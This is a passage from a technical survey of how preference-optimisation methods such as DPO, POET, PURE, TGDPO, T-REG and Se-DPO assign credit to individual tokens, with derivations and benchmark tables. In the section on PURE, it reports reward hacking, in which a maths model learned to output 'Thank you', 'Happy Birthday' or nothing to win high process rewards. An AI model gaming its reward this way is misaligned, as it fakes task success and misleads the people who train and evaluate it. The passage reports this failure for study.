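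The shape of the decay also mattered. On Gemma, a cut-off after the early tokens scored 54.7 and a linear decay 54.5, compared with 59.7 for exponential weights. Shao and colleagues describe the first two as worse than DPO, but both score slightly higher than DPO in their tables. Weights that fall as a power of the position scored 57.7. They beat exponential weights by 71.2 to 66.4 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of technical questions, but with longer answers. Reducing the weights slowly, without reaching zero, seems to work better than dropping the later tokens.

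### Training on the start of a response

If early tokens carry most of the information about which response people prefer, a developer could discard the rest. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, tried this by keeping only the first part of every response, with the preference labels unchanged. They trained reward models from Gemma 2B and measured accuracy on RewardBench, a set of comparisons in which the better answer is known. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on the Skywork data and measured its length-controlled win rate.

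| Share of each response kept | 100% | 50% | 40% | 33% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, Skywork data | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 70.0 | 69.9 |
| Reward model, UltraFeedback data | 73.9 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 70.2 | 63.6 |
| Reward model, RLHFlow data | 66.0 | 72.2 | 69.7 | 62.4 | 55.6 |
| Reward model, SHP data (human-written) | 70.1 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 68.8 | 67.1 |
| DPO win rate | 24.9 | 25.2 | 24.9 | 23.5 | 21.1 |

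Half of each response was about as useful as the whole response, and more useful on the RLHFlow data. A quarter was too little for DPO, since the model scored 21.5 before any preference training. People wrote the responses in SHP, so the SHP result suggests that the effect isn't limited to machine-generated text.

Accuracy changed much more in some categories than it did overall. On the Skywork data, keeping 40% raised accuracy on reasoning comparisons from 70% to 81% but lowered it on ordinary chat from 81% to 70%. Qi and colleagues caution that training on truncated data may improve benchmark scores while moving the model further from what people value.

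In *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) truncate the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one. They call this prefix-oriented equal-length training (POET). It changes the data but not the loss, so it works with both DPO and SimPO.

Xiao and colleagues use the derivation of DPO on token rewards to prove that comparing equal-length prefixes can lead to the same optimal policy as comparing complete responses. The rewards collected in a prefix, plus the soft value of what remains, equal the prompt's soft value plus the prefix's implied rewards. The DPO loss is therefore correct for prefixes if the labels reflect both the prefix and its best possible continuations. But real labels apply to complete responses, and truncation could reverse some of them. To check this, Xiao and colleagues had a model complete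 the shortened response, then used a reward model to score the result against the untouched one. The original order held in 91.4% to 98.5% of pairs, depending on the dataset.

POET raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 12.9 to 24.7 on Mistral Base and from 16.9 to 28.4 on Llama 3 Base. The gains on stronger models were smaller, at 4.5 points for Llama 3 Instruct and 1.3 for Gemma 2. Llama 3 Instruct's Arena-Hard score fell from 36.3 to 29.1 as its answers became shorter, and Arena-Hard doesn't correct for length.

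These gains could come from equal lengths or from the emphasis on early tokens. To separate the two, Xiao and colleagues truncated responses on Mistral Base in two ways. One method kept a fraction of each response. The other first cut both responses in a pair to equal length, then kept the same fraction.

| DPO win rate | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of each response's own length | 14.1 | 17.2 | 16.2 | 12.9 |
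| Share of the equalised length | 23.5 | 24.9 | 26.7 | 24.7 |

Keeping only the early tokens added at most 4.3 points, and equalising the lengths added 11.8. SamPO, which also equalises the number of tokens but picks them at random, scored 22.4. D²PO, which emphasises early tokens without equalising, scored 15.1, a smaller gain than Shao and colleagues found on other models. For DPO, removing the length imbalance seems to matter more than emphasising early tokens. SimPO's average already removes most of that imbalance, yet POET still raised SimPO's score from 20.0 to 24.2, while SamPO left it at 19.6. Early tokens therefore seem to have some importance apart from length.

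Even so, the first half of a response can predict a preference that wasn't based on that half. A careless writer is usually careless throughout, so the second half might predict the preference equally well. Training on second halves alone would help to distinguish these explanations. Early tokens can also matter because of what they lead to rather than because of their own quality.

POET's effect also depends on the task. When Xiao and colleagues trained Mistral Base to refuse harmful requests, POET raised the share of safe answers from 45.2% to 82.1%. They attribute this to refusals usually beginning in the first few words. They don't recommend POET for mathematics, where the final answer may decide which response is better. POET also lowered SimPO's win rate by 2.8 points on a Llama 3 dataset where truncation preserved 93.8% of the rankings, which they attribute to the labels that truncation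 reversed. But Mistral Base had the largest gain with only 91.4% preserved, so the share of rankings preserved does not by itself predict when POET will help.

### The minimum for chains of reasoning

In mathematics, one false step can invalidate a whole solution. Developers often score solutions with a process reward model, a network that rates each step. To choose among several finished solutions, they commonly pick the one whose lowest step score is highest. But reinforcement learning on the same scores normally adds them up. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Summation* that this mismatch encourages reward hacking, in which a model gets high rewards without doing the task well.

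Their method, PURE, uses the minimum in training too. If step $w$ has the lowest reward in a solution of $n$ steps, the return from step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & t \le w, \\ 0 & t > w. \end{cases}$$

Every step up to the worst one shares the blame, because it led there, and later steps get none. To avoid rewriting the training code, Cheng and colleagues keep the sum but change the rewards in it:

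$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/\eta}}{\sum_{j} e^{-r_j/\eta}}\; r_i.$$

At low temperatures, nearly all the weight goes to the step with the lowest reward. The weights add up to one, so this version has no length term, unlike the soft minimum that Yang and colleagues used. For example, if every step has a reward of 0.2, the sequence scores 0.2 whether it has ten steps or thirty.

In a nine-step solution from Cheng and colleagues' training runs, the first three steps only planned the calculation, and the fifth went wrong. Summing the rewards gave the planning steps returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, so training would make them more likely even though the solution failed. With the transformed rewards, every step had a negative return, and the fifth had the lowest, −0.32. A model trained on the sum can therefore learn to plan at length and never solve the problem, which Cheng and colleagues observed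 in practice.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 maths problems. When they summed the rewards, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average over five maths benchmarks had fallen to around 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. When they took the minimum, training was stable for more than 200 steps and the reported average reached 49.3%, though the five scores in their table average 48.3%. Training only on whether the final answer was correct also gave 48.3%, but took about three times as many steps to reach the same accuracy on one of the benchmarks.

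The result is stronger evidence against the sum than for the minimum. A sum grows with the number of steps, while a minimum stays within the range of a single reward, which Cheng and colleagues give as one reason for the minimum's stability. An average would also stay within that range, but it would still let good planning steps compensate for a wrong calculation, so it might fail in the same way as the sum, but more slowly.

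Taking the minimum delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. At around step 270, the process rewards rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The process reward model reads from left to right and rates each step without information about whether another will follow, so it gave these replies high scores. They contained no mathematics and so had no bad step to lower the minimum. Checking the final answer on about a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the benchmark average to 53.3%. However, nearly all of that improvement came from one benchmark, on which accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%.

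## Which tokens receive the credit, and methods that redistribute it

Averages, discounts and minimums combine existing token rewards. DPO learns its token rewards from comparisons of complete responses, and its loss depends only on each response's total reward. Suppose a response was rejected because of one false date. DPO can lower the probability of the date, the sentence around it or the response's opening phrase, and the loss can fall by the same amount in each case.

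Credit assignment means working out which tokens made a response good or bad. A model can rank responses correctly and still assign credit to the wrong tokens. For example, if a response is bad because it invents a date, but the penalty falls on its opening phrase, the model will avoid that harmless phrase on new prompts and keep inventing dates.

### Tests of DPO's implied rewards

The early evidence in DPO's favour comes from a small experiment in 2024. Rafailov and colleagues took a summary of a Reddit post whose writer receives an offer of 38k for an entry-level position and wonders whether to negotiate. They planted two errors in the summary, changing the offer to 250k and the job to a management position, and computed the implied reward of every token under a DPO-trained Pythia 2.8B. The false salary and the false job title stood out, while the other tokens kept similar rewards in both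 versions. The model also distinguished the second error separately, rather than marking down everything after the false salary.

This is what good credit assignment would look like, but the team showed only a few examples and called for a larger study. A detail that contradicts the source text is also easier to locate than a weak argument spread over a paragraph. A stronger test would be to plant errors in thousands of responses and count how often the lowest implied rewards fall on them.

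The beam search experiment described earlier is a less direct test. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the gain from five beams is similar to what others got by searching with a separately trained value function. But the search also uses the reference policy's log-probability, which could be responsible for the improvement. Running the same search on the reference policy alone would help test this.

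Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They examined two answers to a question asking which number comes first when 5, 13, 99, 1 and 22 are put in descending order. DPO gave most tokens nearly the same implied reward, though it gave lower rewards to a few wrong ones, such as "13" in the losing answer. Their method, DPO-BMC, gave higher rewards to important words such as "descending order". This comparison covers a single pair, so it has the same weakness as the edited summary.

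On held-out pairs, the average difference between the total implied rewards of the preferred and dispreferred responses was 0.54 for DPO and 0.74 for DPO-BMC. The preferred response had the higher total in 72.2% and 73.6% of pairs, respectively. DPO-BMC therefore separates responses slightly better, but these totals can't show where in the response the difference comes from.

*Se-DPO* trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with DPO on 2,000 preference pairs and, at 15 checkpoints, ranked the tokens of 200 samples by the size of their implied reward. The top fifth of tokens early in training overlapped by only 56% with the top fifth at the end. Two random fifths would overlap by 20%, so the early ranking contains some information but is not reliable.

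Some change in the rankings is unavoidable, since every implied reward starts at zero and the first rankings reflect only a few updates. *Se-DPO* also cites an earlier finding that implied rewards give too much importance to punctuation and line breaks, and attributes this to the early stage of training. Its evidence is that the ranking becomes more stable later in training, but a stable ranking can still be wrong.

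A related problem appears when developers use a DPO-trained model to score text. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin et al., 2025) compares the implied reward with an explicit reward model, which computes its score from the network's internal representation of the response. The implied reward usually generalises worse, even when both use the same data, loss and underlying model. Razin and colleagues trace this to a heavier reliance on superficial token-level cues, which makes the implied reward less reliable when the same content is worded differently. They found evidence against a popular alternative explanation, that a model has to learn to write good answers before its implied reward can identify them.

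Because token probabilities must sum to one, a token's implied reward can depend on wording as well as meaning. Suppose the reference policy begins an answer with "Yes" 40% of the time and "Certainly" 40% of the time. If training on preferred answers that begin with "Yes" raises its probability to 80%, "Certainly" can have at most 20%, so its implied reward becomes negative even though it means the same thing. An explicit reward model can raise the scores of both.

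### What a weight does to the return

Several methods try to improve the split by multiplying each token's log-ratio by a weight $c_t$ inside the DPO loss:

$$u_c = \sum_{t} c_t^w\, \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{w,t} \mid s_t^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,t} \mid s_t^w)} - \sum_{t} c_t^l\, \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{l,t} \mid s_t^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,t} \mid s_t^l)}.$$

Any fixed score for a complete response is trivially a return. A policy that fits the preferences through this sum is not automatically the best policy for that return under some KL penalty, though it is in DPO.

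The property survives if the weight depends only on the prefix. Let the KL penalty at prefix $s$ have strength $\beta c(s)$ instead of $\beta$, and write $V^c$ for the resulting soft value. Working backwards from the end of the response gives

$$\beta\, c(s_t) \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, a_t) + V^c(s_{t+1}) - V^c(s_t).$$

The soft values cancel along the response as they did before, so

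$$G(y) = V^c(x) + \sum_t \beta\, c(s_t) \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The weighted sum therefore equals the return minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The only change is that the KL penalty is stronger at some prefixes than at others.

If the first token in the two-token example has weight 2 and the second has weight 1, the optimal policy picks *a* first with probability 0.564 instead of 0.625. The weighted implied rewards for the first and second tokens are 0.239 and 0.470 in *aa*, and −0.272 and 0.288 in *ba*. The totals still differ by ln 2, which gives the correct preference probability of 2/3.

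Doubling the weight moved the first choice closer to the reference policy, although developers usually add weight to a token because they want training to change it more. This works early in training, when doubling a token's weight doubles its update. Once the policy fits the preferences, a larger weight means that a smaller change in probability accounts for the same difference in return. The outcome in practice depends on how long training runs.

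If the weight also depends on which token the model chooses, some policy still fits the preferences exactly, but it generally isn't the best policy under the weighted penalty, because shifting probability between two tokens with different weights also changes how strongly the penalty applies. If the weights depend on whether a response was preferred or rejected, the response no longer has a single score, so the weighted sum can't be its return.

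Token weights can also affect training without improving how credit is divided among tokens. Multiplying all the weights by the same number is equivalent to changing $\beta$, so a method that does this may beat DPO only because DPO's $\beta$ was badly chosen.

### Extra weight where two responses differ

DPO-BMC changes both the data and the loss. First, GPT-4 edits the dispreferred response, using the preferred one as a guide, to produce a new preferred response. The two responses in each pair then share more of their wording, and the remaining differences are more likely to explain the preference. The loss gives extra weight to the tokens that differ:

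$$c_t = 1 + \min\left(\frac{1}{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)},\, \delta\right).$$

A differing token gets more weight when the current policy assigns it a low probability, up to a limit set by $\delta$. With the best setting, $\delta = 3$, these weights lie between 2 and 4. Training treats them as constants when computing the gradient. All other tokens have a weight of 1.

For the preferred response, the aim is to concentrate on tokens that the model hasn't yet learned to produce. For the dispreferred response, Jiang and colleagues rely on a pattern they found during training, in which the first token of a wrong passage tends to have a low probability and the tokens after it have higher ones. If a wrong answer begins with "New", for example, "York" may follow almost automatically. Penalising "New" more than "York" makes sense in terms of advantage, since most of the value is lost when the model commits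 to the wrong answer.

They tested the rewritten data and the weights separately. The question-answering and maths columns below give average accuracy for Llama 2 7B. The next two columns give length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. In the row labelled "Scores from another model", a separate language model rated each token's effect on quality.

| Training | Question answering | Maths | Llama 3 8B Base | Mistral 7B Base | Average length, Llama 3 |
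|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 61.3 | 48.3 | 16.0 | 15.1 | 1,713 |
| Scores from another model | 61.5 | 48.2 | 17.2 | 15.3 | 1,702 |
| Confidence weights only | 62.5 | 48.8 | 17.7 | 16.4 | 1,890 |
| Rewritten data only | 63.4 | 49.1 | 20.6 | 18.6 | 1,269 |
| Both (DPO-BMC) | 65.1 | 49.6 | 22.4 | 20.8 | 1,285 |

Rewriting the data accounts for most of the improvement. It also shortens the answers by about a quarter, probably because the two responses in a pair then differ less in length and style. The weights add 1.3 to 2.2 points to the win rates, with or without the rewritten data, and slightly lengthen Llama 3's answers.

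The weights seem to have some effect of their own, but this could come from larger total weights as well as better credit. The weights are never below 1, so a pair with many differing tokens gets a larger total weight, as if $\beta$ were higher for that pair. With $\delta = 1$, every differing token gets a weight of 2, and the method still beat DPO on question answering but did worse than with $\delta = 3$. This suggests that varying the weights helps, although raising $\delta$ also raises the average weight. A DPO run with a similarly increased $\beta$ would be a useful comparison.

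The weights in DPO-BMC's sum depend on which tokens the other response contains, so the same response can get different scores in different pairs. The weighted sum therefore also isn't a return under a single reward.

### Importance weights from two contrasting models

In 2024, Liu, Bai and colleagues introduced TIS-DPO, which stands for token-level importance sampling DPO. Importance sampling estimates an average over one distribution using samples from another, giving more weight to under-represented samples. Liu and colleagues argue that in ideal data for DPO, every token of a preferred response would have the same expected reward, and likewise for dispreferred responses, because then no token would matter more than another. Real data isn't like this, so they reweight it.

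The weights come from two language models, $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$, one inclined towards good responses and the other towards bad ones. Before clipping to limit extreme values, the weight on a token is

$$c_t = \exp\left(\pm \mu \log \frac{\pi^+(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi^-(y_t \mid s_t)}\right),$$

with a plus sign in the preferred response, a minus sign in the dispreferred one, and $\mu > 0$. Tokens that the better model favours therefore count for more in a preferred response and less in a dispreferred one. The loss applies these weights to DPO's log-ratios and includes a weighted version of TDPO's sequential KL terms. Liu and colleagues tried three ways to obtain the two models: giving one model contrasting prompts, fine-tuning separate models on preferred and dispreferred responses, and running DPO once with the normal labels and once with the labels reversed. They report improvements over several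 baselines in helpfulness, harmlessness and summarisation.

The importance-sampling argument doesn't fully justify the loss. An importance weight normally multiplies a whole term in an average, but here it multiplies part of a sum inside the logarithm of a logistic function. An unbiased estimate of that sum would not generally give an unbiased estimate of the loss. Because of the opposite signs, a response also scores differently when it wins than when it loses, so the sum is not a return under one reward. The formula doesn't require the weights to average to one, so they can change the effective $\beta$ as well as how credit is split among tokens.

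### Guidance from an earlier DPO model

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TGDPO*, take their token signal from a model that has already completed DPO training. If $\hat r_t$ is a token's implied reward under that earlier model, the weights are

$$c_t^w = 1 + \alpha \hat r_t, \qquad c_t^l = 1 - \alpha \hat r_t.$$

A token with a positive reward gets a larger upward update in the preferred response and a smaller downward update in the dispreferred one. The constant $\alpha$ has to be small enough to keep all the weights positive.

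Their derivation replaces $\beta$ with $\beta c_t$ in the KL penalty and solves for the best next-token probabilities at each position. It treats each position as a separate problem with an immediate reward, so the solution contains a normaliser for every prefix. The difference $\delta$ between the two responses' normalisers remains in the Bradley–Terry formula, which becomes $\sigma(u_c + \delta)$.

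Zhu and colleagues drop $\delta$ because it does not depend on the policy being trained and the logistic function is increasing. Any policy change that increases $\sigma(u_c)$ on one pair therefore also increases $\sigma(u_c + \delta)$. This holds for a single comparison with a fixed label, but training has to balance many comparisons, and people disagree. Suppose people prefer the first response two-thirds of the time and $\delta = 1$. Fitting this preference requires $u_c + \delta = \ln 2$, so $u_c$ should be −0.31. Without $\delta$, the fitted value is $u_c = 0.69$, which moves the policy in the opposite direction.

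As shown above, soft values would remove the need for $\delta$ if the weights depended only on the prefix, but TGDPO's weights also depend on which response won. In the two-token example, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and the optimal policy's implied rewards as guidance, *aa* scores 0.83 at that policy when it wins and 0.56 when it loses. *ba* scores 0.08 when it wins and −0.08 when it loses. The formula then gives a 71.3% chance that people prefer *aa* to *ba* and a 38.3% chance that they prefer *ba* to *aa*, which add up to more than 100%.

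TGDPO nevertheless outperformed DPO when Zhu and colleagues tested both methods on four combinations of model and preference labels, using Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. Its win rate was higher by 1.7 to 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 2.2 to 4.3 points on Arena-Hard, though these win rates are not length-controlled. *Se-DPO* later reported length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores for one of the four combinations, 40.1 for TGDPO and 38.2 for DPO, so length doesn't seem to explain the gain there.

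Zhu and colleagues also tested what happens when the guidance comes from a worse model:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 34.8 | 26.7 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.01$ | 41.7 | 30.4 |
| TGDPO guided by the first DPO model | 42.8 | 34.3 |
| TGDPO guided by the second DPO model | 43.9 | 34.3 |

Better token rewards made little difference in the last two rows, which they interpret as showing that TGDPO is robust to the quality of its token rewards. But if the gain came from better credit assignment, better token rewards should have helped. The weaker DPO model may, however, have divided credit among the tokens equally well, since a model's win rate does not measure its credit assignment. A run with the same weights shuffled among the tokens would show whether the division matters.

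In the table, reducing $\beta$ alone raised DPO's AlpacaEval 2 score by 6.9 points, whereas TGDPO scored 2.2 points higher than the better DPO model. Tests of a weighted loss therefore need a carefully tuned $\beta$ for DPO before gains of this size can be attributed to how the loss distributes credit among tokens.

It is also unclear how TGDPO's weights could have much effect. With $\beta = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, a token that became twice as probable under the earlier DPO model has a reward of about 0.007 and a weight of 1.0035. Unless the implementation rescales the rewards, weights so close to 1 would make TGDPO almost identical to DPO. Yet when training continued until the loss levelled off, TGDPO kept its AlpacaEval 2 score of 43.9, while DPO's fell to 30.7, about the same as before preference training, and SimPO's fell to 4.6. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this is because the token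 rewards already distinguish good tokens from bad ones, but differences in other training settings could also be responsible.

### Regularising towards self-generated rewards

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T-REG*, leave DPO's sum as it is and add a second term to the loss. Their token rewards come from asking a language model to rewrite a response in two ways. One prompt asks for a version that is more helpful, correct, coherent and concise, and the other for a version that is less so. Both prompts contain the original response. The method then measures how probable each original token would be as the next token of each rewrite:

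$$\hat r_t = \sigma\left(\log \frac{\pi_{\text{eval}}(y_t \mid x_{\text{better}}, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{eval}}(y_t \mid x_{\text{worse}}, y_{<t})}\right) - 0.5.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{eval}}$ is the scoring model and $y_{<t}$ is the earlier tokens of the response. A token that is three times as probable in the better rewrite gets a reward of 0.25, and one that is equally probable in both gets zero. The rewards require no extra training and always lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

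The added term encourages the policy to make high-reward tokens more probable and low-reward tokens less probable, in both responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{T-REG}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\left[w \left(\sum_{t} \beta \hat r_t^w \log \pi(y_{w,t} \mid s_t^w) + \sum_{t} \beta \hat r_t^l \log \pi(y_{l,t} \mid s_t^l)\right)\right].$$

The factor $w = \sigma(-u)$, where $u$ is the quantity inside DPO's logistic function, is large when the model ranks the pair wrongly and small when it ranks the pair correctly. Zhou and colleagues use $w$ to balance the two parts of the loss, and treat it as a constant when computing the gradient.

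This loss produces nearly the same updates as TGDPO's, although the two look quite different. DPO's own gradient is also proportional to $w$. Adding the two parts pushes each token of the preferred response up in proportion to $w(1 + \alpha \hat r_t)$ and each token of the dispreferred response down in proportion to $w(1 - \alpha \hat r_t)$, which are exactly TGDPO's weights. The remaining differences are the source of the token rewards and the sum that determines $w$, which is weighted in TGDPO and unweighted in T-REG.

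T-REG leaves the sum inside the logistic function unweighted, so the sum is still DPO's return. But training no longer settles on the policy that fits the preferences exactly. When people disagree about a pair, DPO reaches a point where the updates that raise and lower each token's probability cancel on average. T-REG's added term raises the probability of a token with positive $\hat r_t$ whether its response won or lost, so it keeps moving the policy past that point. This helps if the self-generated rewards are right about the token and hurts otherwise.

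Zhou and colleagues report that T-REG improved on DPO by up to 3.8 points of length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 4.4 points on Arena-Hard, using Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The length-controlled score matters because the rewriting prompts include instructions to be concise or verbose, so the token rewards may partly measure brevity. The method also adds new information, the scoring model's assessment of each response. A control that supplied this assessment as one number for the whole response would test whether the benefit comes from placing it on particular tokens.

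Ji and Wan (2026) reran TIS-DPO and T-REG alongside their own method, TLRS-DPO, which keeps the DPO loss and adds a penalty for tokens in the dispreferred response that have become unusually probable compared with the reference policy. It finds these tokens by comparing each token's log-ratio with the median for that response, so it needs no other model.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | GSM8K accuracy | Safe answers (%) |
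|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.7 | 51.2 | 58.3 | 76.2 |
| TIS-DPO | 67.4 | 59.9 | 63.4 | 82.9 |
| T-REG | 68.2 | 61.3 | 64.1 | 83.6 |
| TLRS-DPO | 70.6 | 64.1 | 67.5 | 86.8 |

The token-level methods were also less affected when Ji and Wan reversed 20% of the preference labels. DPO's AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell by 8.7 points, compared with 5.4 for TIS-DPO, 4.1 for T-REG and 2.9 for TLRS-DPO.

These are Ji and Wan's own implementations, and the gains are suspiciously large. Their version of T-REG beats DPO by 9.5 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, while T-REG's inventors claimed at most 3.8. Their ablation also suggests that token scoring explains only part of their own method's gain. Without it, the method still beat DPO by 2.7 points on a subset of GSM8K, about a third of the full improvement.

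### Weights that change during training

The most important tokens change during training, so weights fixed at the start may soon be out of date. *Se-DPO* recalculates the weights at every step from the current model. A small network computes each token's weight from the size of its implied reward and the reference policy's entropy at that prefix, which measures how uncertain the reference policy is about the next token. *Se-DPO* then scales the weights to average one within each response.

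The reasoning treats each implied reward $\hat r_t$ as a true reward $r_t^*$ plus independent noise with variance $\sigma_t^2$. To minimise the variance of the weighted sum while keeping $\sum_t c_t |r_t^*|$ fixed, the weights should satisfy

$$c_t \propto \frac{|r_t^*|}{\sigma_t^2}.$$

Tokens with large rewards and little noise get the most weight. The true rewards and the noise are unknown, so the method uses the current implied reward and the reference entropy instead. The entropy is a reasonable substitute for the noise, since its rank correlation with how much a token's implied reward varied over the second half of training was 0.86.

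Weighting tokens to reduce noise means that the weighted sum no longer equals the sum of the true rewards. Suppose two tokens have rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 and equal noise. Their weights are 1.8 and 0.2, and the weighted sum is 1.64 instead of 1. Although the weights average to one, this response counts as if $\beta$ were 64% higher, so normalising the weights doesn't keep the effective $\beta$ constant. The network also trains on the same loss as the policy, so it can reduce the loss by shifting weight between tokens without improving the policy.

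*Se-DPO* describes a larger weight as a weaker KL penalty, but its equations imply the opposite. The penalty coefficient multiplies the log-ratio in its formula for the token reward, so a position with a weaker penalty should have a smaller weight in the sum. The paper acknowledges that its normalisers do not cancel and calls the loss an approximation. Soft values would fix this if the weights depended only on the prefix, but Se-DPO's weights also depend on the chosen token, the current policy and, through the average, later tokens. At any point in training, each response has a single score, unlike in TGDPO, but this score is not a return under a fixed reward that training could fit.

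The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, in that order. The reward models PairRM and ArmoRM labelled the preference pairs, with ArmoRM used for the two smaller models. In the row for frozen weights, the weights stayed fixed after the first few per cent of training.

| Method | Llama 3 8B, PairRM | Llama 3 8B, ArmoRM | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.7 / 30.4 | 40.8 / 36.2 | 29.6 / 23.2 | 40.8 / 26.4 |
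| Frozen weights | 42.3 / 31.2 | 41.2 / 38.3 | 30.1 / 23.8 | 41.2 / 27.3 |
| TGDPO | 43.9 / 34.3 | 42.5 / 40.5 | 35.8 / 25.4 | 43.0 / 30.7 |
| Se-DPO | 47.2 / 42.6 | 50.6 / 43.3 | 34.2 / 28.8 | 44.4 / 29.6 |

Se-DPO beats DPO and frozen weights in all eight comparisons, and TGDPO in six. It takes about 7% longer to train than DPO. The frozen weights are a weak control, however, because they were taken when the implied rewards had barely moved from zero. TGDPO's guidance is also fixed, but it comes from a finished DPO model, and it beat the frozen weights in all eight comparisons. Token rewards from a finished model may therefore be useful even if they don't change during training.

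The comparison with DPO has other weaknesses. The DPO and TGDPO scores are identical to those in Zhu and colleagues' paper, so they probably come from that team's training runs. The Se-DPO runs on the two smaller models also used LoRA, which updates only a small set of added parameters. The result also depends on the length of the warm-up, the period of ordinary DPO training before the weights take effect. On Llama 3.2 3B, Se-DPO scored 28.8 on Arena-Hard with a 4% warm-up, but 22.1 with none and 22.8 with 20%, both below DPO's 23.2.

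Length accounts for little of the AlpacaEval 2 gain. On Llama 3 8B with ArmoRM labels, Se-DPO's answers had an average length of 2,215, compared with 1,837 for DPO, but its length-controlled win rate was still 9.2 points higher. (The lengths given for DPO and SimPO exactly match those that Meng and colleagues published in 2024 for their own models, so they may not be new measurements.)

On MT-Bench, which rates answers out of 10, Se-DPO scored 7.4 to DPO's 8.0 with PairRM labels, and 6.9 to DPO's 8.2 with ArmoRM labels. With PairRM labels, Se-DPO scored above 9 in writing and the humanities but only 4.6 in coding, 4.5 in reasoning and 3.9 in maths. Better credit assignment should help most in the last three, where one wrong token can ruin an answer.

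## Estimating the value of a partial response by rollouts

Implied token rewards come from a model's probabilities, so a high or low reward is only indirect evidence that a token changed the outcome. A more direct test is to stop a response partway, have a model finish it many times, and count how often the result is good. If the success rate is 80% when the model continues from just before a sentence and 20% when it continues from just after, that sentence probably made the response worse.

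### From completions to advantages

Take a prefix $s$, sample $K$ completions from a policy $\pi$, score each finished response, and average the scores:

$$\hat V(s) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k.$$

This is a Monte Carlo estimate, which approximates an exact average by averaging over random samples. It is unbiased for any $K$, so the average of many repeated estimates would approach the true value of $s$ under $\pi$. The method needs a way to score new responses, such as an answer checker or a reward model, so a fixed set of preference pairs is not enough.

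When the only reward comes at the end, a token's advantage is the change in value that it causes:

$$\hat A(s_t, a_t) = \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t).$$

For the last token, the final score replaces $\hat V(s_{t+1})$. In the two-token example, the reference policy's value is 0.520 at the prompt and 0.693 after *a*, and the final score of *aa* is 1.386. The two tokens of *aa* therefore have advantages of 0.173 and 0.693.

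*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2025) gives an example from mathematics. The problem is to find $g(4)$, given that $f(x) = 2x - 3$ and $g(f(x)) = 5 - 4x$. The response sets out to find $f(4)$, when it should find the $x$ for which $f(x) = 4$. That step has an advantage of −0.6 and every later step has an advantage of zero, so the response is penalised for choosing the wrong approach but not for the arithmetic that followed from it.

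Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, points out that restarting from a prefix by feeding the text back into a model does not restore its exact internal state during generation, and cites evidence that this adds noise to token-level credit. Zhang recommends repeating nominally identical restarts to measure that noise. With an agent that browses the web or edits files, the developer also has to restore the pages or files as they were at that point.

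### Whose value the rollouts estimate

The value of a prefix depends on which policy completes it, because different policies complete the same prefix differently. The table gives four values for each prefix of the two-token example.

| Prefix | Reference policy | KL-penalised optimum | Soft value | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.520 | 0.866 | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| *a* | 0.693 | 1.109 | 0.916 | 1.386 |
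| *b* | 0.347 | 0.462 | 0.405 | 0.693 |
| Change from prompt to *a* | 0.173 | 0.243 | 0.223 | 0 |
| Change from prompt to *b* | −0.173 | −0.404 | −0.288 | −0.693 |

The first two columns show the average reward when the named policy finishes the response. The soft value is the optimal policy's average reward minus its KL penalty, and the last column shows the reward for the best completion. In the bottom rows, changes under the reference policy are the advantages in TDPO's derivation, changes in soft value are DPO's implied token rewards, and changes in the last column are negated regrets.

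In all four columns, *a* scores higher than *b*, but this isn't guaranteed, as the TDPO example showed. If the return of *ab* drops to −ln 8, *b* scores higher under reference rollouts, which average −0.347 after *a* and 0.347 after *b*, but *a* still scores higher under rollouts from the KL-penalised optimum, which average 1.281 after *a* and 0.462 after *b*.

Which value to estimate depends on the purpose. PPO improves the current policy in small steps, so it needs the current policy's values, and developers have to repeat the rollouts as that policy changes. A developer who wants to know which tokens the fully trained policy should favour needs the soft value. Zhang includes the completing policy, the length limit and the scorer in the definition of credit, so two studies that use different policies to finish a response are measuring different quantities.

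### Estimating the soft value

Sampling from the optimal policy would require having already trained it, but rollouts from the reference policy are enough to estimate the soft value. Start from the soft Bellman equation, divide by $\beta$ and exponentiate:

$$e^{V^*(s)/\beta} = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[e^{r(s,a)/\beta}\, e^{V^*(s')/\beta}\Big].$$

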